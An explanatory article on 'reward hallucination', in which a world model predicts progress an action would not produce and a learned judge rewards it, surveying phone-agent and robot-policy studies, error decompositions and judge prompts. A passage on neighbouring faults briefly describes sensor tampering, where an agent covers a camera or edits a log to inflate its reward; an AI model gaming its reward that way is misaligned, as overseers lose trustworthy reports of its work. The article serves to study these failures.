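# Reward hallucination: when a learned judge rewards predicted progress that does not happen

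## How an agent comes to be rewarded for a predicted outcome

Reward hallucination is a fault in AI systems that score an agent's actions on predicted outcomes. One learned model predicts an action's outcome, and a second learned model scores the prediction. The fault occurs when the prediction shows progress that would not happen, so the action's score is higher than it deserves. This can arise wherever a system uses a predicted outcome before the real one, or in place of it. Software agents that operate phones and websites and robots that practise inside a learned simulator both work this way.

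Suppose a phone agent has to move a file into another folder, and it proposes tapping a certain point on the screen. Before the system executes the tap, a model draws the screen that should come next, showing the file in its new folder. A vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) compares the drawing with the task and scores the tap 0.9 out of 1, so the system executes it. On the real phone, the tap lands just beside the button and the file doesn't move. This example is invented, but *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar file-moving task in which the same tap scored −0.8 or 0.9 depending on the predicted screen, though there the false prediction led to the low score.

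### The four parts and the two uses

The system has four parts: an agent, a world model, a judge, and a step that uses the judge's score. The agent proposes actions, and the world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, defines a world model the same way. The predicted state may be a screenshot, a video, a written description of a page, or a vector of numbers that only other networks can use. Here ŝ denotes the predicted state, and s' denotes the true next state, the one that would follow the action in the real environment. The judge is a learned model that scores how far a state or an action advances the task. For a phone agent, it can be a general vision-language model working from a written prompt. For a robot, it can be a small classifier that separates finished from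 unfinished states.

One use of that step is to choose among candidate actions before the agent acts. *Code2World* (Zheng, Zhong et al., 2026) calls its version "Propose, Simulate, Select". The agent proposes several actions for the current phone screen. For each action, the world model writes code for the screen that would follow and renders it as an image. A scorer then picks the action whose predicted screen best serves the goal. The agent itself does not change. If the scorer picks badly, the agent sees the real screen a moment later and may be able to recover.

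The other use is training in imagination, which means reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) on rollouts that the world model generates. A rollout is a sequence of states and actions, and the world model predicts each state from the one before. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains robot policies this way, with a simple reward. At every step of an imagined rollout, a small classifier decides whether the predicted state satisfies the task, and the reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The rollout stops once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90, which also keeps the learner from collecting reward after the task is done. The real environment supplies none of these rewards. A false success does more harm than a single bad choice, because training makes the mistaken action more likely in future.

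*Dream to Remember* reports training no reward model for a second world model, A2World, because A2World was not accurate enough for optimizing a policy inside it.

### Why people build it

Real trials are slow or expensive, and some cannot be undone. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, observes that reinforcement learning has done best in games, mathematics and coding, where trying an action takes little time or money. Elsewhere, the bottleneck is the time, money or materials needed to obtain a reward through actions such as running a robot, waiting for a machine-learning experiment to finish or using up laboratory supplies. A world model between the agent and the environment would supply the reward using fewer of these resources.

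Training on real robots also causes wear and breakage. A policy needs both successes and failures to learn from the difference, and in a world model it can get them "without repeatedly failing on real hardware" (*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, 2025). This only works if the world model predicts failure when the policy's actions would fail in reality. Prophet, the paper's world model, produced some realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target, even when its fine-tuning data contained only successful demonstrations.

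For phone and web agents, the worry is more often about irreversible actions. Zheng and colleagues give the examples of confirming a payment and deleting important data. They also warn in their impact statement that a world model that hallucinates false safety cues could lead an agent to take a harmful action. Previews are most useful before irreversible steps, but that is also where a false preview does the most damage.

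The web-agent version dates to *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to prevent mistakes such as repeatedly buying a non-refundable flight ticket. The agent sampled several candidate actions. A language model trained on page transitions then described in words what each action would change on the page, an off-the-shelf language model scored the descriptions, and the agent took the action with the highest score. In preliminary tests, language models of the time picked the true next page from two options only 54.75% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. But the models chose better actions when shown what each candidate led to, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73%. These results led Chae and colleagues to train a separate world model to predict the outcomes.

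### Two errors inside one score

To say exactly when a reward is too high, let J(ŝ) be the judge's score for the predicted state, and let R be the reward that a state deserves, judged correctly. (In practice the judge usually sees the goal, the action and the current screen as well, so J(ŝ) is shorthand.) The system pays out J(ŝ). It ought to pay R(s'). The difference splits in two:

J(ŝ) − R(s') = [J(ŝ) − R(ŝ)] + [R(ŝ) − R(s')]

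The first bracket is the judge error, the difference between the score and the correct reward for the predicted state if that state were real. The second is the evidence error, the difference between the correct rewards for the predicted state and the true next state. This split only adds and subtracts R(ŝ), but it is useful because the two errors have different causes and need different fixes.

In the file example, suppose a state deserves a reward of 1 if the file is in the new folder and 0 if nothing has changed. The predicted screen shows the file in the new folder, so R(ŝ) = 1, but nothing moved on the real phone, so R(s') = 0. The judge gave the predicted screen 0.9, slightly less than it deserved. The judge error is therefore 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, the evidence error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the excess reward is their sum, 0.9.

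A judge that read every screen perfectly would correctly give a score of 1 to a screen showing the file in the right folder. The judge error would fall to zero, but the excess reward would rise from 0.9 to 1. So a judge's accuracy on real screenshots, however high, does not limit the evidence error.

Reward hallucination is a reward that exceeds what the true next state deserves because the predicted state shows progress that would not occur. In the formula, the total is positive because the evidence error is positive. If the world model had correctly predicted that the file would stay put, but the judge had misread the screen and given 0.7, the reward would also have been too high, but the whole 0.7 would be judge error. The test by Chae and colleagues comes close to isolating judge error. It gave GPT-4o the true next state for each of ten candidate actions, so world-model errors could not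 affect its choice, and GPT-4o still missed the annotated action 27% of the time.

An evidence error can also make a good action score low, when the predicted state wrongly shows no progress. This is a hallucinated failure. In the phone study by Xu and colleagues, the low-scoring tap would have closed a dialog box that was in the way, but the world model predicted that the box would remain. An agent that chooses among candidate actions may discard the right one as a result.

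The two errors also differ in what it takes to measure them. To measure the judge's error, a person can look at a predicted screen, decide what score it would deserve, and compare that with the judge's score, without touching the phone. Measuring the evidence error requires s', so somebody has to carry out the action or already have a recording of it. The world model was meant to avoid that work. Developers can therefore check a judge fairly easily while knowing little about how often the predicted screens it scores are false.

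The correct value of R is usually clear at the end of a task, but halfway through, people may disagree on whether opening a menu counts as progress. If the environment is partly random, R(s') has to be an average over the states that could follow, or bad luck would count as a false prediction. Neither problem arises in the file example, because the reward can be determined by looking in the folder.

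*On Training in Imagination* (ArXivIQ, 2026) summarizes work by Nadav Timor and colleagues, who similarly split the error in the total reward over many steps into a part due to the dynamics (the predicted transitions) and a part due to the reward model. They use this split to work out how to divide a fixed data budget between recording transitions and labelling rewards.

Confidence reduction lowers the reward when a prediction looks unreliable, and an invalidity rule gives no reward when the prediction fails a reliability test. In the formula, both change J but leave ŝ unchanged, even if it is false. Cutting the score in the file example from 0.9 to 0.3 deliberately introduces a judge error of −0.7, which partly offsets the evidence error of 1 and leaves the reward 0.3 too high. If the prediction had been true, the same cut would have made the reward for a good tap 0.7 too low, so both methods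 depend on whether the system can tell which predictions are unreliable.

Anyone who looks at a visibly impossible prediction in context can tell that it is false, such as when an object teleports across a table or a screen fills with controls that the app does not have. A plausible but false prediction is harder to detect because it shows a state that could occur but would not follow from this action in this situation. The predicted screen with the file in its new folder is plausible because phones show such screens every day, and nothing in the picture reveals that the tap missed the button.

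### Neighbouring faults and other names

A judge can give too much reward even when no world model is involved. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) describes agents rewarded by a vision-language model that measured how closely a trajectory matched the written instruction. Some trajectories scored as close matches although the agent had not done what the instruction asked. The judge misread a record of what the agent had actually done, so the excess reward came from judge error alone. In sensor tampering, the agent interferes with the record itself, for example by covering a camera or editing the log from which its reward is computed. Reward hallucination needs no interference, because the evidence is already false when the world model produces it. The agent may have done nothing wrong in proposing its action.

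"Reward hallucination" does not appear to be an established research term, although similar phrases exist, such as "hallucinated reward error". In *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) writes that DreamerV3, an agent that learns in imagination, "hallucinates rewards" 50 times higher than reality when real rewards are sparse. Khassanov calls the wider pattern of high imagined returns and failure at the actual task the "exploitation gap". The factor of 50 comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher on one family of maze tasks, so it should not be treated as typical.

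The closest existing terms come from robotics. *WoVR* (2026) uses "hallucinated success" for a long imagined rollout in which prediction errors build up until it ends in success where the real attempt would have failed. The policy then learns to pursue the imagined result. *HaWMPO* (2026) refers to "seemingly successful" steps. *Rollback* (2026) uses "false positive" for a failed imagined branch that the reward model labels a success. This term is broader than reward hallucination because it also covers a judge that misreads an accurate prediction. *Rollback* tested for false positives by replaying the recorded actions of eight failed robot episodes in the world model, five times each, and found none in the 40 rollouts. The result is encouraging but limited, since it rests on only eight distinct episodes, all from one task.

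Older work on planning emphasizes the state. *Hallucinating Value* defines hallucinated states as model-generated states that are not real states of the environment, and proposes that an agent goes wrong when it adjusts its estimates for real states towards the values of hallucinated ones. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, by Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, describes "delusional behaviors" in planning agents and adds an evaluator to reject the bad targets. These terms fit the visibly impossible prediction well but the file example less well, because a screen with the file in its new folder is a real state of the phone that a different tap would have reached.

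## How a generator comes to show progress that would not happen

A world model that draws images usually makes a prediction in three stages. An encoder compresses the current image into a latent code, a compact array of numbers. A dynamics model predicts the code for the next moment from this code and the action. A decoder then turns the predicted code back into an image. Developers train all three on a limited set of recordings, and each can make errors in situations that the recordings hardly cover. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) sorts these errors into three kinds by the stage where they arise.

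### Where the error enters

Perceptual hallucination arises in the encoder and decoder, so the reconstructed scene differs from the real one before the model predicts anything. In Hansen and Wang's example, the model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model then predicts movement through the wrong maze. If a real wall is missing from the reconstruction, the prediction can show the agent reaching a goal that it could not reach in the real maze.

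Action-marginalized hallucination arises in the dynamics model when the predicted next state hardly depends on the action, so the model produces a likely continuation of the scene whatever the agent does. This kind leads most directly to reward hallucination. If the people in the training recordings nearly always hit the right button, the likely continuation is a moved file, and the model will predict one even when the agent's tap misses. Hansen and Wang test for this kind of hallucination by shuffling the actions among examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring actions.

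Scene-diverging hallucination appears as a rollout goes on. The prediction departs from what really happens by showing something physically implausible, such as the ball in the video game Pong teleporting back into play after a point.

Each stage works on the output of the one before, so an early error carries through to the later stages. Even a perfect dynamics model could not restore a wall that the encoder left out.

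### Thin data

Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds occur mainly because the model has too little data on some combinations of states and actions. To study this, they built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recorded episodes (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and Atari games. It includes the true action and reward at every step, and researchers can run the simulators to check what really follows an action. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

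Hansen and Wang then looked for warning signals that need no labelled errors and no extra training. The first is how much the predicted code changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The code for a fabricated scene tends to change a lot. The second is how much the prediction still shifts during the last of the refinement steps that produce it. The third is how much the predictions disagree when the model repeats them from different random noise. All three rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical amount of motion.

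On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error, where 1 would mean identical ordering. Hansen and Wang also measured how well the signals detected two faults, using AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen faulty case above a sound one (0.5 is guessing). The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging rollouts, meaning those no more accurate than repeating the last frame. A measure of scene motion alone scored 0.80 and 0.93, respectively. The signals therefore improve on scene motion for ignored actions but add almost nothing for diverging rollouts.

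Low rollout error also doesn't guarantee a correct reward, because the error is averaged over the whole image, while the evidence that a task is finished may occupy only a small part of it. A predicted phone screen can be almost entirely right but show the file in the wrong folder. Even if the signals correlate well with image error, they may not catch that mistake.

If sparse data causes the errors, better coverage should reduce them. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the training frames and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%, so Hansen and Wang continued training with coverage-aware sampling, which samples every task equally often and needed no new recordings. Rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels on a standard scale of image accuracy. Shuffling the actions also raised the error more than before, which means the predictions depended more on the action.

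Rebalancing did not help with the ten held-back tasks, where rollouts stayed about 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. Those tasks needed new data, so Hansen and Wang used the round-trip signal to steer an agent towards situations that the model predicted badly, and collected 50 episodes per task. After further training on these episodes, rollouts were 3.0 decibels better than repeating the last frame. With data from people playing freely, they were 3.9 decibels better. Both results come from a small model and simulated tasks, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether they carry over to much larger models or real robots.

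In *WFM-Eval*, Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on training data among larger video models. They compared generated robot videos with real recordings of the same tasks and counted phantom objects, which appear from nowhere or vanish. On GR1, which contains humanoid-robot clips, five models produced between 0.108 and 0.210 such events per frame. On AgiBot, which contains two-armed kitchen tasks, the range was 0.256 to 0.341. Cosmos Predict2, a model built for robotics, had the lowest rate on GR1 and the highest on AgiBot. Khose and colleagues conclude that specialized training helps within the range of its data and hurts outside it.

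A newer model can be worse in this respect. On GR1, Predict2.5 produced 52% more phantom appearances than Predict2, although it kept objects in steadier positions. On a separate set of tasks, robot policies built on Predict2.5 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for those built on Predict2. A comparison of only two models can't show that the phantoms caused the difference in success rates.

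A phantom matters for reward when it involves an object the task is about. If a cup appears on a shelf, it looks delivered, and if a cup vanishes from a table, the table looks cleared. The *WFM-Eval* counts do not separate these phantoms from harmless ones in the background. The counts also depend on a single object detector, whose mistakes can register as phantom events.

### Unreachable states and wrong outcomes

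Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, classify false predictions by what the environment allows. Let s be the current state and a the action. R(s) is the set of states that could come next under any action, and R(s, a) is the smaller set that could come next under a. A predicted state ŝ is a hallucination if it lies outside R(s, a), which can happen in two ways:

- Unreachable state: ŝ is not in R(s), so no action could produce it. An object appears from nowhere, or the agent passes through a wall.
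- Incorrect action outcome: ŝ is in R(s) but not in R(s, a). Some other action would have produced it.

The predicted screen with the moved file is an incorrect action outcome, the type of error that naturally results when the generator ignores actions. A teleporting ball is a different type of error, an unreachable state.

Unreachable states often look impossible, and incorrect action outcomes often look plausible. There are exceptions because reachability depends on the environment, while spotting an error depends on what the observer knows. Suppose that moving the file takes at least two more taps. A screen that shows it moved after one tap is unreachable, yet it looks like any ordinary folder. In another case, the agent presses "Back" and the predicted screen shows the file moved. A different tap may lead to that screen, but anyone who knows the agent pressed "Back" can see that the prediction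 is wrong. Perceptual hallucination can also hide errors. If the encoder has already replaced the walls of a maze, a step through a real wall can look legal in the reconstructed maze.

Alrasheed and colleagues derive a detector for each type from Bayes' rule:

p(ŝ | s, a) ∝ p(ŝ | s) · p(a | s, ŝ)

The left side is the probability of the predicted state given the current state and the action. The first factor on the right is the probability that the predicted state would follow the current one, whatever the action. A low value points to an unreachable state. The second factor is the probability that a was the action, given the states before and after. If this factor is low, it points to an incorrect action outcome.

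To estimate reachability, the detector uses a network trained to recover real next states from noisy copies. It flags a prediction when the network indicates that a large correction would be needed. To check consistency with the action, another network infers the action from the states before and after, and the detector compares this guess with the action actually taken.

The reachability detector reached an AUROC of 0.801 in Wall and 0.691 in PointMaze, two simulated navigation environments. The action detector scored 0.490 in Wall, no better than guessing. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the world model receives the action as input, so even its false predictions are usually consistent with that action. The action detector can then infer the action correctly whether the prediction is true or false. Adding the action as an input to the reachability detector did not improve its score,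 which was 0.799. They expect the action detector to be more useful where one action can have several outcomes, but they tested only deterministic environments.

Alrasheed and colleagues labelled a prediction incorrect if its error was above the median, without recording which type of error it was, so these scores are not detection rates for the two types. The action detector may be bad at finding incorrect action outcomes, or Wall may have produced few of them. But a reachability detector is not designed to flag a state that another action would have reached, so it would not flag the moved file.

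The same network can also nudge a prediction towards the reachable states, but this cut the error of a single prediction by only 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that no such correction can remove an error that has moved the prediction from one reachable state to another.

### Why errors may lean towards success

Evidence errors may flatter an action more often than they count against it, at least in robotics, where the training data come mostly from successful demonstrations. People record a robot doing a task properly and often filter out the failures. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, propose that a world model trained on such data behaves roughly as follows:

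p(video | first image, action) ∝ p_prior(video | first image) · p_residual(video | first image, action)

The prior covers what usually happens in similar scenes, and in the training data that is success. The residual adds what the model has learned about the effect of the particular action. If the prior is strong and the residual weak, the model will still predict success when the grip is slightly too loose.

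To measure this "optimism bias", Yang and colleagues altered successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example through a weak grip, an early release or an overshoot, and checked how often the generated video preserved the failure. The 12 model configurations preserved between 12.8% and 87.2% of the failures, and nine preserved fewer than half. Further training on mostly successful GR1 data raised the two-billion-parameter DreamDojo model's completion rate on ordinary actions from 14% to 92%, but lowered its failure preservation from 48.7% to 23.1%. In the 14-billion-parameter version, completion rose from 18% to 92% and failure preservation stayed at 12.8%.

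Vision-language models judged these videos and agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time, but the results still include some judge error. A model can also score well because its videos are too poor to show a recognizable success. In their pilot study, Yang and colleagues raise this caution about Wan 2.1, the model that scored 87.2%.

People judged the videos in a test from *DreamTrue* (2026), so the test is better evidence about the generator itself. World models predicted the outcomes of 240 action sequences from four robot policies on three simulated two-armed tasks. For the baseline, the line relating the predicted success rate y to the true rate x was y = 0.919x + 0.087. This line overestimates the success rate by 8.7 percentage points for a policy that never succeeds and by almost nothing for one that always succeeds. The excess came largely from videos that showed a completed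 task after a failed grasp. Training on the outcomes of alternative actions cut the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Adding failures to the training data is an obvious way to test whether their absence makes the model optimistic, and *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated ones for this reason. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), fresh failures reduced optimism by 12.4 points but also lowered the values the model gave to actions that really succeeded. Labelling every altered action as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded, also reduced optimism, but the model separated good actions from bad ones much less well than it did with the paper's own method. A model that always predicted failure would have no optimism bias, but it would hallucinate a failure for every good action.

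Some generators instead tend to show too little change. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five pretrained world models on simulated robot interactions that included many botched grasps. The best model predicted the objects' motion only 10.4% more accurately than a copy of the first image, and two were worse than the copy. In the predictions, objects stayed near their starting positions even when the robot had pushed or turned them. This error can inflate the reward when it hides that the robot knocked an object over, but not when the robot was supposed to move the object, because the prediction then shows no progress. After training on a simulated dataset with many failures, two models' errors fell by about a quarter, but the error of a third, DreamDojo, rose from 9.57 to 11.81.

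*WorldFailBench* (2026) found a related insensitivity in seven world models. When a change to the scene altered a policy's success rate, the models understated the size of that effect in 95.2% of the tested cases. A model that misses a fall in the success rate makes the policy look more reliable than it is.

The generator's input could also bias it toward showing progress. Some generators receive a written instruction, with or without the motor commands, and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" describes the finished state. The generator could generate that state from the words alone. The evidence is thin. In *MiraBench*, the text-driven models received a written description of the failing action, and Kling 3.0 Omni, which completed every ordinary task, still preserved only 35.9% of the failures. But the 14-billion-parameter Cosmos-GR1 preserved more failures when driven by text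 (30.8%) than by motor commands (15.4%). Because the text described the failure, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating a goal. A direct test would give the same generator the same action with and without the goal.

All these measurements come from robot manipulation. They make it credible that generators lean toward showing success there, but they do not establish the same for phone or web agents, whose training recordings and typical mistakes are different.

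### How errors build up over steps

A rollout builds each prediction on the last, so a small error can carry the model into situations that its training data covered poorly, where its next error is likely to be larger. Alrasheed and colleagues found that, without correction, the average error in Wall rose from 1.77 after one step to 2.37 after five and 2.83 after nine. In a PointMaze rollout, the imagined agent had drifted by step 17 into a part of the maze that the real agent never visited.

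The error also became more concentrated. The most suspicious fifth of the image patches held about a third of the total error in single-step predictions, but more than 80% deep into a rollout. Most of the picture can therefore remain accurate while the part showing the agent is badly wrong.

Phones pose an added difficulty because much of their state is off screen, such as saved notes, text typed into another app and the page that "Back" will return to. A world model that receives only screenshots has to reconstruct this state from screens it generated itself. *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a rollout contextually consistent if some plausible sequence of hidden phone states could have produced all its screens. A rollout can fail this test even when each screen looks normal, for example because a saved bookmark has disappeared or the home screen has come back without the app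 that the agent needs.

Fu and colleagues ran 12 models through 500 recorded phone tasks, using each predicted screen as the input for the next. GPT Image 2 scored 99.9 out of 100 for producing readable, usable screens, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 99.6. But no model scored above 16.7 for progress, the share of the recorded actions that a rollout could support before its first breakdown. The image model FLUX.2-dev scored 94.1 for usability and zero for progress. Nothing after the first breakdown counts toward the progress score, so a score of 16.7 does not mean that 83% of the screens were false.

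Giving the models up to three earlier screens and actions improved continuity more than progress. Code2World's score for preserving earlier states rose from 21.7 to 38.0, but its progress score rose only from 9.1 to 9.5. Fu and colleagues inspected rollouts by hand and found that many with high consistency scores still showed the wrong item selected or an old search query.

In another 200 tasks, an agent chose its own actions inside the generated phone. With GPT-5.5 as the world model and with access to earlier screens, the score for milestones completed in order was 70.9 out of 100. This score calls for caution because GPT-5.5 was also the agent and the judge. Annotators had confirmed on an Android emulator that the tasks were possible, but the judge looked for the milestones only in the generated screens. A world model that showed every tap working would score well even if the same taps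 would fail on a real phone. As the world model, GPT-5.5 was prompted to show the result of a click, such as an opened menu or a ticked checkbox, which encourages it to show taps working.

Fu and colleagues also sorted 200 failed rollouts from GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2 by main cause. About 42% came from missing knowledge of how an app or Android behaves, such as what appears after tapping a save button. Another 33% came from a small early error that grew as the model reused its own screens, and 25% came from lost context. The causes often overlap, because missing knowledge can produce the early error.

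A test that supplies the real screen at every step does not measure this growth, so a good single-step score is weak evidence that a world model can support training in imagination. An agent that looks only one step ahead from a real screen avoids the growth, but not the errors caused by missing knowledge. If the model has not learned what a button does, even its first prediction can be false.

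## How a judge scores a predicted outcome and why it accepts false ones

A false prediction earns an undeserved reward only if the judge scores it as progress. The judge could in principle detect the error, but the main designs give it little means of doing so.

### What the judge receives and returns

In the simplest design, a judge decides whether a generated video shows a finished task. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, built such a system, later named WorldGym, to estimate a robot policy's performance without running the robot. The policy receives a starting image and chooses an action, and a video model generates the frames that should follow. The policy then chooses its next action based on those frames. When the rollout ends, GPT-4o receives a selection of the frames and the written task, explains its reasoning and answers yes or no. The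 share of yes answers over many rollouts is the policy's estimated success rate.

The judge's accuracy depends heavily on which frames it sees. In an early version, GPT-4o saw only the first and last frames, and it judged recordings from LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, correctly 59% to 83% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. Quevedo and colleagues found it significantly more accurate with the whole video, but WorldGym's released code uses only frames 0, 20 and 40, according to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026). Three frames may not show whether the gripper carried a carrot to the plate or the carrot jumped there by itself, so a prediction that is visibly impossible in the full video can look ordinary to the judge.

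*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy in imagination, using WorldGym's video model. The policy acts for up to 40 steps, and GPT-4o receives every third frame along with the instruction. GPT-4o returns 1 if it judges that the robot completed the instruction and 0 if not, and this score is the only reward for the rollout.

Neither prompt includes the robot's motor commands, so GPT-4o can assess whether the video looks like a finished task but not whether it follows from what the robot did.

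Phone agents often use the judge to choose between actions instead. *ViMo* (2025) does this in the same way as Code2World, but it generates the next phone screen directly as an image. Only the order of the candidates matters here, so a judge that overrates every screen by 0.2 still makes the same choice. A false prediction does harm when it moves a bad action above a good one, for example when a tap that misses its button gets a score of 0.9 and the correct tap gets 0.7. A model that picks the best screen will choose a candidate whose screen shows far more progress than the others, even though such a candidate might deserve extra suspicion.

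*StateFactory* (March 2026) turns a state into a structured description and scores it by its distance from the goal. In the file example, the description might list the file with the attribute "location: old folder", while the goal has "location: new folder". A developer can see which attribute produced the score, and the background of the picture no longer affects it. But if the world model wrongly predicts "location: new folder", the distance is zero and the action gets full credit. Structured descriptions can reduce the judge error, but the evidence error remains. RewardPrediction, the benchmark introduced with StateFactory, also captures only the judge error unless it compares predicted states with what actually happened.

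### Imagined success against real success

Quevedo and colleagues tested their system by running OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy, in both the LIBERO simulator and their video model. The "true" success rate in this test therefore comes from the simulator, not a real robot. They also added random noise to OpenVLA's actions to create policies unlike those in the training data.

| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Imagined success |
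|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The unaltered policy had supplied some of the video model's training data, and its imagined success rate was too low in every group. The noisy policies almost always failed in LIBERO, but their imagined success rates were much too high. With the least noise, 50 of every 100 imagined runs succeeded, against 9 in LIBERO. At these rates, at least 41 of the 50 imagined successes would be false. The standard error on the imagined rate is large, at 0.15, but much smaller than the gap of 0.41.

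The system ranked the noisy policies correctly, as Quevedo and colleagues stress, but the ranking breaks down when the two halves of the table are combined. Averaged over the four groups, the unaltered policy succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in imagination. The policy with the least noise succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in imagination. If the two experiments weighted the tasks equally, the video model scored a nearly useless policy slightly above a fairly good one. The difference between 42% and 50% is within the margin of error, but the good policy should have scored far higher.

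The paper attributes the excess to the world model hallucinating success more often when the actions are unfamiliar. Judge error could produce the same success rates. GPT-4o rarely mistook a failure for a success on real and simulated recordings, which supports the paper's explanation, but none of those recordings was a generated video of an erratic arm. In some of the paper's examples, the generated video is clearly wrong. In one, an orange disappears. In another, a stove turns red before the gripper has turned it on, and a judge asked whether the stove is on would be right to answer yes.

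*WorldGym*, a later version of the work by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, compares imagined success rates with those of real robots and reports that they correlate highly. A second-hand summary on the site Papernotes gives a correlation of 0.78 across tasks. It lists success rates of 70.6% real and 67.4% imagined for OpenVLA, 20.0% and 23.8% for the policy Octo, and 18.5% and 15.5% for the policy RT-1-X.

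Rates this close would make WorldGym useful for comparing policies, but they would not show that individual rewards are correct, because false successes and false failures offset each other in an average. Suppose 70 of 100 real runs succeed. If the system misses 18 of those successes and wrongly rewards 15 of the 30 failures, it reports 67 successes. The estimate is off by only three points, yet 15 of the 67 rewards are false. That may not matter when choosing between two policies, but a policy that learns from each reward separately is affected by all 15.

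In October 2026, Scardecchia and Yang ran the same 17 robot tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and five world models of their own. The standard world model had a correlation of 0.51 with real success rates over all tasks and policies. When it refined each prediction in two steps instead of ten to save computing time, the correlation fell to 0.21, and the system ranked Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better in reality. One of the new designs, trained to make the next latent code easier to predict, had a correlation of 0.62 with ten steps and 0.67 with two. The judge was the same throughout, so these differences come from the generated videos, but each design had only one training run in this test.

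The pooled correlation also hides weak results for single policies. With ten steps, the standard world model's correlation was 0.58 for Octo, 0.40 for OpenVLA and 0.11 for RT-1-X, each with a standard error of at least 0.20. For RT-1-X, a high imagined success rate on a task barely predicted how well the real robot would do on it.

Evaluators therefore have to establish agreement for the specific policies they are testing. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an artifact of the model. The noisy versions of OpenVLA illustrate the problem with new states. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which draws on more than 324,000 evaluation rollouts with seven world models, found that reliability also depends on the metric, the training data and how the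 model represents actions.

In World-Gymnast, Sharma and colleagues tested the trained policy on real robots. Training raised the policy's success rate from 4% to 72% at putting an eggplant in a blue sink, from 8% to 78% at putting it in a yellow basket, and from 40% to 58% at opening a drawer. Success at closing the drawer stayed at 62%. Gains this large would be hard to explain if most of the rewards had been wrong. But we can't tell from them how many were wrong, because the imagined success rates (58% before training and 74% after) come from a different set of tasks.

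A comparison method in the same paper did worse. It trained the policy to imitate only the imagined rollouts that a vision-language model labelled successful. Real success improved a little on the eggplant tasks but fell from 40% to 30% on opening the drawer and from 62% to 60% on closing it, with both drops within the margin of error. Sharma and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that imitation is more vulnerable to hallucinated videos and wrong verdicts, but they did not count the false successes among the rollouts they kept.

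### The instruction to overlook artifacts

World-Gymnast tells GPT-4o in its prompt that a video model generated the frames and that the video "may contain some artifacts due to the video model capacity". The warning is sensible because generated objects flicker, blur and change shape, and a judge that treated every flaw as a failure would reject many good actions. But the prompt doesn't specify which artifacts to ignore.

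When a predicted video contains an artifact, the judge has to determine whether the success depends on it. Suppose the gripper closes beside a cup, and a few frames later the cup is in the gripper anyway. The video ends in success only because of that jump, so a judge that ignores the artifact rewards a miss. In another video, the gripper grasps the cup properly, but the handle flickers on the way to the plate. The flicker doesn't affect the outcome, so a judge that rejects the video because of it rejects a sound grasp.

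The early WorldGym prompt also told GPT-4o to disregard the identity of objects where necessary, because the video had a low resolution. If the task was to put a particular object in a basket, putting any object there would count. This avoids penalizing a policy because an object is hard to recognize, but it means that a robot could be credited with success after picking up the wrong thing. Policies do make this mistake, as in an example from Sharma and colleagues where a policy that had to put a blue cup on a plate picked up the wrong cup.

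A strict judge can also hinder training. World-Gymnast compares eight rollouts of the same task and discards the group if all eight get the same reward, since there is then no difference to learn from. If a strict judge rejected all eight for their artifacts, the policy would learn nothing from that task. WorldGym's video model renders arm movements well but has trouble with contact between objects, so a strict judge could disproportionately penalize the actions that manipulation tasks require.

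This dilemma is inferred from the wording of the prompts. Measuring it would require scoring the same generated videos with and without the warning and comparing both sets of scores with the real results of the same actions. Judge prompts for phone agents, like those in the study by Xu and colleagues, raise the same problem with screens. One way to ease it is to replace the general warning with specific questions, such as whether the cup moved only while the gripper held it. The structured physical checks discussed later are based on this idea.

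### Why false evidence passes

The most basic reason a judge accepts false outcomes is that it never receives the true next state. This follows directly from scoring a prediction in place of the outcome. General knowledge is enough to reject a prediction in which a cup teleports, but to recognize a plausible but false prediction, the judge needs information about what the action was and what it does in this situation.

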